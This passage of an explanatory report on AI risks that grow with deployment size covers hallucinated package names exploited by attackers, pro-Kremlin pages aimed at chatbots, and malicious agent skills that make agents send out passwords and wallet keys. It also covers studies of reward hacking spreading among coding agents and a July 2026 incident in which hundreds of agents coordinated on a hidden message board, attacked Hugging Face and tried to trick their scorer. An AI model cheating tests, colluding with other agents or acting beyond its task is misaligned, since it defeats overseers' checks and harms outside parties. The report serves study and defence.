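Attackers can query the same models as everyone else, as *Importing Phantoms* (2025) points out. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of the 2026 study costs about $1,160, and registration is free. If F is $1,160 and the other figures from the payment example stay the same, an attack is profitable with more than 116,000 users.

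Within six months, however, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names that the five models invented, about 1%. At least one of the registered packages contained malware, while others may belong to defenders or to people with honest projects. Registrations may be few because each name comes up rarely. The 104 shared names appeared 2,699 times, so the average one came up about once in 7,700 answers, and not every programmer who sees a name installs the package.

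Churilov's list of shared names was on the open web by mistake for six months. People registered published and unpublished names at the same rate, about 1%. But the study could have detected only a rise to about 10% or more, and the archive containing the list had just 20 downloads, so this is weak evidence that publishing such names is harmless.

An experiment showed that the attack can work. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, registered one invented package name, and within weeks 237 code repositories had downloaded the package, as 張 (2026) reports in *幽靈依賴* ("Ghost dependencies"). Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that in August attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. Their names resembled those that models invent, but plausible names fool people too, so it is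 hard to tell how much the attackers relied on AI. Churilov found at least 23 names that the models still suggest even though the registries had already removed malware published under them.

### Pages written for chatbots to repeat

Chatbots that search the web can pick up false stories from it. The best-known suspected source is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). One sign is low traffic. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

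NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story 33.55% of the time, debunked it 48.22% of the time and gave no answer the rest of the time (infoDOCKET, 2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, found much lower rates. In both Manchester and Bern, its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each prompt four times per chatbot. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim, and most of the others cast doubt on it or treated it as one of several conflicting reports. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the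 story as disinformation. An author at the University of Technology Sydney retried some of NewsGuard's prompts and found no Pravda links, but called the test anecdotal (UTS (2025)).

The Harvard study attributes the Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which reputable sources have published little. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that mainstream outlets had not covered, so the chatbots used whatever sources they could find.

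This explanation fits the evidence well, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist gets the most from a false story where nobody else has written anything on the subject, and according to the study, people may sometimes create data voids deliberately. Lawfare describes a similar process, in which a story fills fringe websites until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it. It is unclear how often this affects ordinary users, who rarely ask such specific questions. Both tests also used chatbots from early 2025.

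It is also unclear whether the network was created because chatbots became popular. The stories in NewsGuard's sample go back to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots are unlikely to have been the original audience. Their popularity could still have given the network a reason to grow. For a propagandist, v is influence instead of money, and a page that chatbots repeat has more influence when more people ask them questions.

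A developer could test for this weakness before release by putting pages with harmless false claims in a chatbot's search results and counting how often it repeats the claims. The test would not show how many such pages other people will write.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

An open marketplace gives attackers a more direct route. OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on its user's behalf, went viral in the first half of 2026. Users can extend it with skills, written instructions that direct the agent to use files, passwords, the network and other programs. Anyone with an account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace.

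Malicious skills appeared within weeks of ClawHub's launch, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills. The security firm Koi checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that a wider scan then found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, and later counts reached 1,184.

Those 1,184 skills came from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 (*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026)). The attackers gave many of them names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. Once installed, the skills directed the agent to find and send out passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. F was close to zero because each attempt required little more than a text file.

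The rising count doesn't prove that attackers responded to OpenClaw's popularity, because investigators were also checking more skills. The malicious share fell from about 12% in the first scan to about 8% in the second. A comparison with similar marketplaces that stayed small would be better evidence. But attackers could not have uploaded malicious skills to a trial of OpenClaw limited to a few hundred users and a dozen skills written by its own developers.

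Conventional scanners have trouble finding malicious skills because they look for malicious code, while a skill can do harm through instructions in ordinary English. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that three security scanners disagreed on 38% of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Users weren't making up for this, since 78% of skills had no stars and no comments. The number of visible skills had nearly doubled in 91 days, faster than people could review them.

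### Can hired testers get there first?

A developer can pay people to attack a system before release, and this may work well for any one weakness. Churilov was not an attacker but found the 104 shared names, and sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI and a security firm in April 2026. PyPI replied that its existing rules left only 41 of the disclosed names open to registration. *Importing Phantoms* notes that defenders have also registered some invented names to keep attackers out. A tester could likewise have predicted that strangers would abuse a marketplace that accepted anyone with a week-old account.

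But testers work to a budget, while attackers put in more effort when there is more to gain. If new attackers keep joining until no profit is left, together they will spend about N × q × v. In the payment example, that is $100 for the pilot, $1 million at 100 million users and $10 million at a billion. A developer who spends $50,000 on testing has matched what attackers would spend on a system with five million users. The developer doesn't have to match attackers dollar for dollar, because it has some advantages, such as access to the system's code and no need to make a profit.

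*Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) presents a game-theory model in which hackers target a system more as its market share grows, regardless of its defences. In the model, better security can even increase the incentive to attack, because it attracts users, and more users make a successful attack more valuable. The result is theoretical, with no data on the size of the effect.

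Testers examine a system as it is on a particular day. The names that coding models invent change from one model to another. On average, any two of the models Churilov studied shared only about 22% of their combined invented names, so a blocklist made for one model would miss many of the next model's. Forecasts of rare faults also assume that queries don't change, but attackers choose queries to cause the fault.

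Herley suggests making attacks less profitable instead of trying to block every one. A small charge on each attempt would do this, like the two-cent cost in the payment example. Decoys, such as fake bank accounts, would waste attackers' effort. A marketplace could ask each publisher to prove who they are, which would make it harder for twelve accounts to publish more than a thousand malicious skills. A developer can take such measures without knowing which weakness attackers will find, though it has to guess how much they stand to gain.

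### Valuable targets with few users

When v is very large, an attack can be profitable even during a small trial. Suppose 50 bank employees try out an AI agent that can approve payments, an attacker has a one in 50 chance of deceiving each of them, and each success is worth $5 million. The expected gain is 50 × 1/50 × $5 million, or $5 million, a hundred times the $50,000 cost of preparing the attack. O'Donnell qualified the Mac forecast in the same way, remarking that the control system of an Iranian centrifuge is worth far more to an attacker than a grandmother's PC.

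*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attacking targets individually is profitable only if value is both visible and concentrated in a few people. Herley's later paper shows how hard it can be to find those people. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker has to find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among everyone else. A bank that announces its pilot in a press release gives attackers such a feature.

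Cryptocurrency developers are another small group that is obviously valuable to attackers, because their computers may hold the keys to large sums. 張 describes a campaign against them by a group linked to North Korea, active since September 2025. The attackers published packages that worked as advertised but pulled in malicious ones, and wrote the documentation so that coding models would recommend them.

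## Large groups of AI agents: cheating and coordination that spread

A group of AI agents can go wrong without any attacker, because the agents read what the others write. An agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a code editor or web browser, and reads the result. Companies now often run many agents at once, each doing part of a job and sharing files and messages.

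A developer who tests a single agent decides what it reads. In a group of a thousand agents, much of what each one reads comes from the others and may include things no tester thought of writing. A model can therefore pass every test on its own and still behave badly in a group.

### Problems that honest code can't solve

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how this works for cheating. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with design and predictions fixed in advance, on six commercial models. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

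Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer whenever that input came up. Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, usually labelled accepted or rejected. The table gives results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from several experiments.

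| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

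The comparison of 94% with 4%, from live teams, probably exaggerates the effect of a cheat in the record. Teams with no cheat in their record were likely to be working on problems where the model seldom cheats. Vaid's later experiments avoid this by planting the record. With no cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat, 96% did. For GPT-4.1 the two rates were 9% and 86%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra they were 17% and 58%.

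Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. The AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

Early warnings reduced cheating. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest agent's warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

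Cheating also carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

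The planted cheater did not cause all of this, since it had only six neighbours and 11% of a network with 191 free agents is about 21 agents. A separate experiment confirmed that watching honest neighbours fail the faulty test also encouraged cheating. A third of the agents in the networks had a different problem, and none of them cheated.

About 80% of the agents in the study ran on one model, and models differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Anthropic's models can still copy cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents code from a model that had learned to cheat in training. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%.

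### When each cheat leads to more than one

A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. For cheating agents, R is the number of other agents that read a cheat multiplied by the chance that each copies it. If R is below 1, each outbreak dies out, and if it is above 1, an outbreak can grow until few agents are left to copy it. The loop gain in the 2010 flash crash had the same threshold.

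Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 10,000 agents, one in 1,000 cheats without having seen an example, and six other agents, chosen at random, read each cheat.

| Chance that a reader copies the cheat | R | Agents that end up cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.25% |
| 20% | 1.2 | About 32% |
| 40% | 2.4 | About 88% |

A test of agents working alone would show a cheating rate of 0.1% in every row, but doubling the chance of copying from 10% to 20% multiplies the final number of cheats by more than 100.

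When agents share a message board, whether cheating spreads depends on the size of the group. If each agent has a one in 100 chance of reading any message and a one in ten chance of copying what it reads, then R, the average number of agents that copy a cheat from one message, is the number of agents divided by 1,000. In a trial with 100 agents, R is 0.1 and every cheat fades. With 10,000 agents, R is 10 and cheats can spread.

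In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 20 simulated workplace tasks. The models took a prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time when they started fresh, and 40% to 95% of the time when the researchers made it look as if the agent was already partway through a harmful plan. The plans were artificial, and the study doesn't estimate R, which also depends on how often agents in a real deployment read one another's work and how quickly they go back to behaving properly.

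Honest solutions can keep R low. Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents, each learning from the previous one's accepted submissions. Across all tasks, honest solutions usually reduced the share of cheats, but on tasks that were hard for the models, cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left the chain. Vaid's problems are the extreme case, because no honest solution could pass.

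Simple defences can also work. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, bred messages designed to convert agents to a cause and make them pass it on. Some spread through six-agent coding teams, but harmful causes spread less well than harmless ones. A brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the messages. The researchers judge the risk to be "real but currently limited".

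### The message board of July 2026

An uncontrolled case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It intended to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 left messages for one another through a shared internal service. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

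On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on a message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July the board held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

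As in Vaid's experiments, impossible tasks set off the cheating. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way. The agents also expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI ran no such check. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model, so it is unsurprising that they made the same mistake, just as employers that use the same screening model make correlated errors.

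The group divided up its work. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents that were almost out of budget to run experiments that were useful to the rest but likely to ruin those agents' own tasks. METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's results alone.

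Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. These agents were already cooperating with the group. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, and nobody ran the same tasks without a board for comparison. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. Those systems made errors that the investigators took some time to notice.

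An earlier warning came in late June, when agents were already using the same service to communicate. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased their messages but left the channel and the impossible tasks in place. The new board appeared two days later.

### Safety work that no agent takes on

A group can also do worse than a single agent even when it has no bad example to copy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model (a manager and eight programmers). Both the agent and the team had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

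The agents had to choose between saving lives and limiting costs, because no software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams chose money more often than lone agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's, which means it missed 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 35 to 36 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task was a poor predictor of its gap on the other. The study treats the lone agent's choice as the right one, which is a judgement, though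 a reasonable one when a missed case is fatal.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They used another model to record whether any agent in the transcripts had tested the finished software, noticed the danger to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but a smaller share on the recommender. Each programmer had done its own part as instructed, which is what its developer would want from an agent working on a small task.

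Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document and a programmer served as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. A version of this also worked for teams writing consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. All the models were Anthropic's.

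### Agents that work for different people

A safety lead is hard to appoint when the agents belong to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied four such settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, patients booking at a full clinic, friends placing a joint order, and programmers merging code before a deadline. In 77 scenarios with up to five models, the paper compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent.

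With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so a test with four agents would have given little idea of how many would do nothing in the larger teams. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

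In the joint orders, agents often checked out too early. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the message containing a friend's request, but the message had reached the text it was working from in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the orders were rerun without the block.

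The coordinator isn't always a fair benchmark, since strangers may not want to share one agent. With better instructions, the clinic teams beat the coordinator, booking 95% of urgent patients properly, compared with 84% for Opus 5. But the right remedy varied by setting, and the researchers found each one only after watching a team fail.

### Simulating the population before release

Testing one agent can predict how a group will behave if the test shows the agent what it would see in the group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a model whether it would share a political post and told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The model almost never shared the post when two of ten accounts had, but it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

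The researchers used these answers to predict how far each post would spread among 1,000 agents, including the point at which it would suddenly take off. Predictions based only on the fraction of contacts, not their number, were wrong. The model was small, and its agents had no memory and could only choose yes or no.

The same approach would give a rough R for Vaid's teams. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate by 41 percentage points, so R is about 0.8 if two teammates read each cheat and about 1.2 if three do. A developer could estimate R from a few hundred runs and then limit how many agents read unchecked work.

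A simulation with too few agents can miss how a larger group will behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words, with points for matching. For one pair of words, individual agents running on a Llama model favored one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other. For another pair and model, the outcome still depended partly on chance until the group had about 10,000 members. The researchers could simulate groups that large because they recorded the model's preferences for every possible memory and used those records to simulate the agents' choices. This method would be impractical for agents that write code for days.

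Testing groups of real agents takes a lot of computation. Running teams of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most experiments have also used copies of a single model, while agents from many companies will meet on the open internet.

A simulation also includes only the channels that its designers know about. OpenAI's plan for its July run had no channel between agents, so a simulation based on it would have predicted zero readers. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that some supposedly separate runs could exchange data. Checking for such links takes little effort and needs no simulated population. OpenAI's July run was itself a test, and its size helped to expose the behaviour, but the agents could reach the outside world, so some of the harm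 fell on another company.
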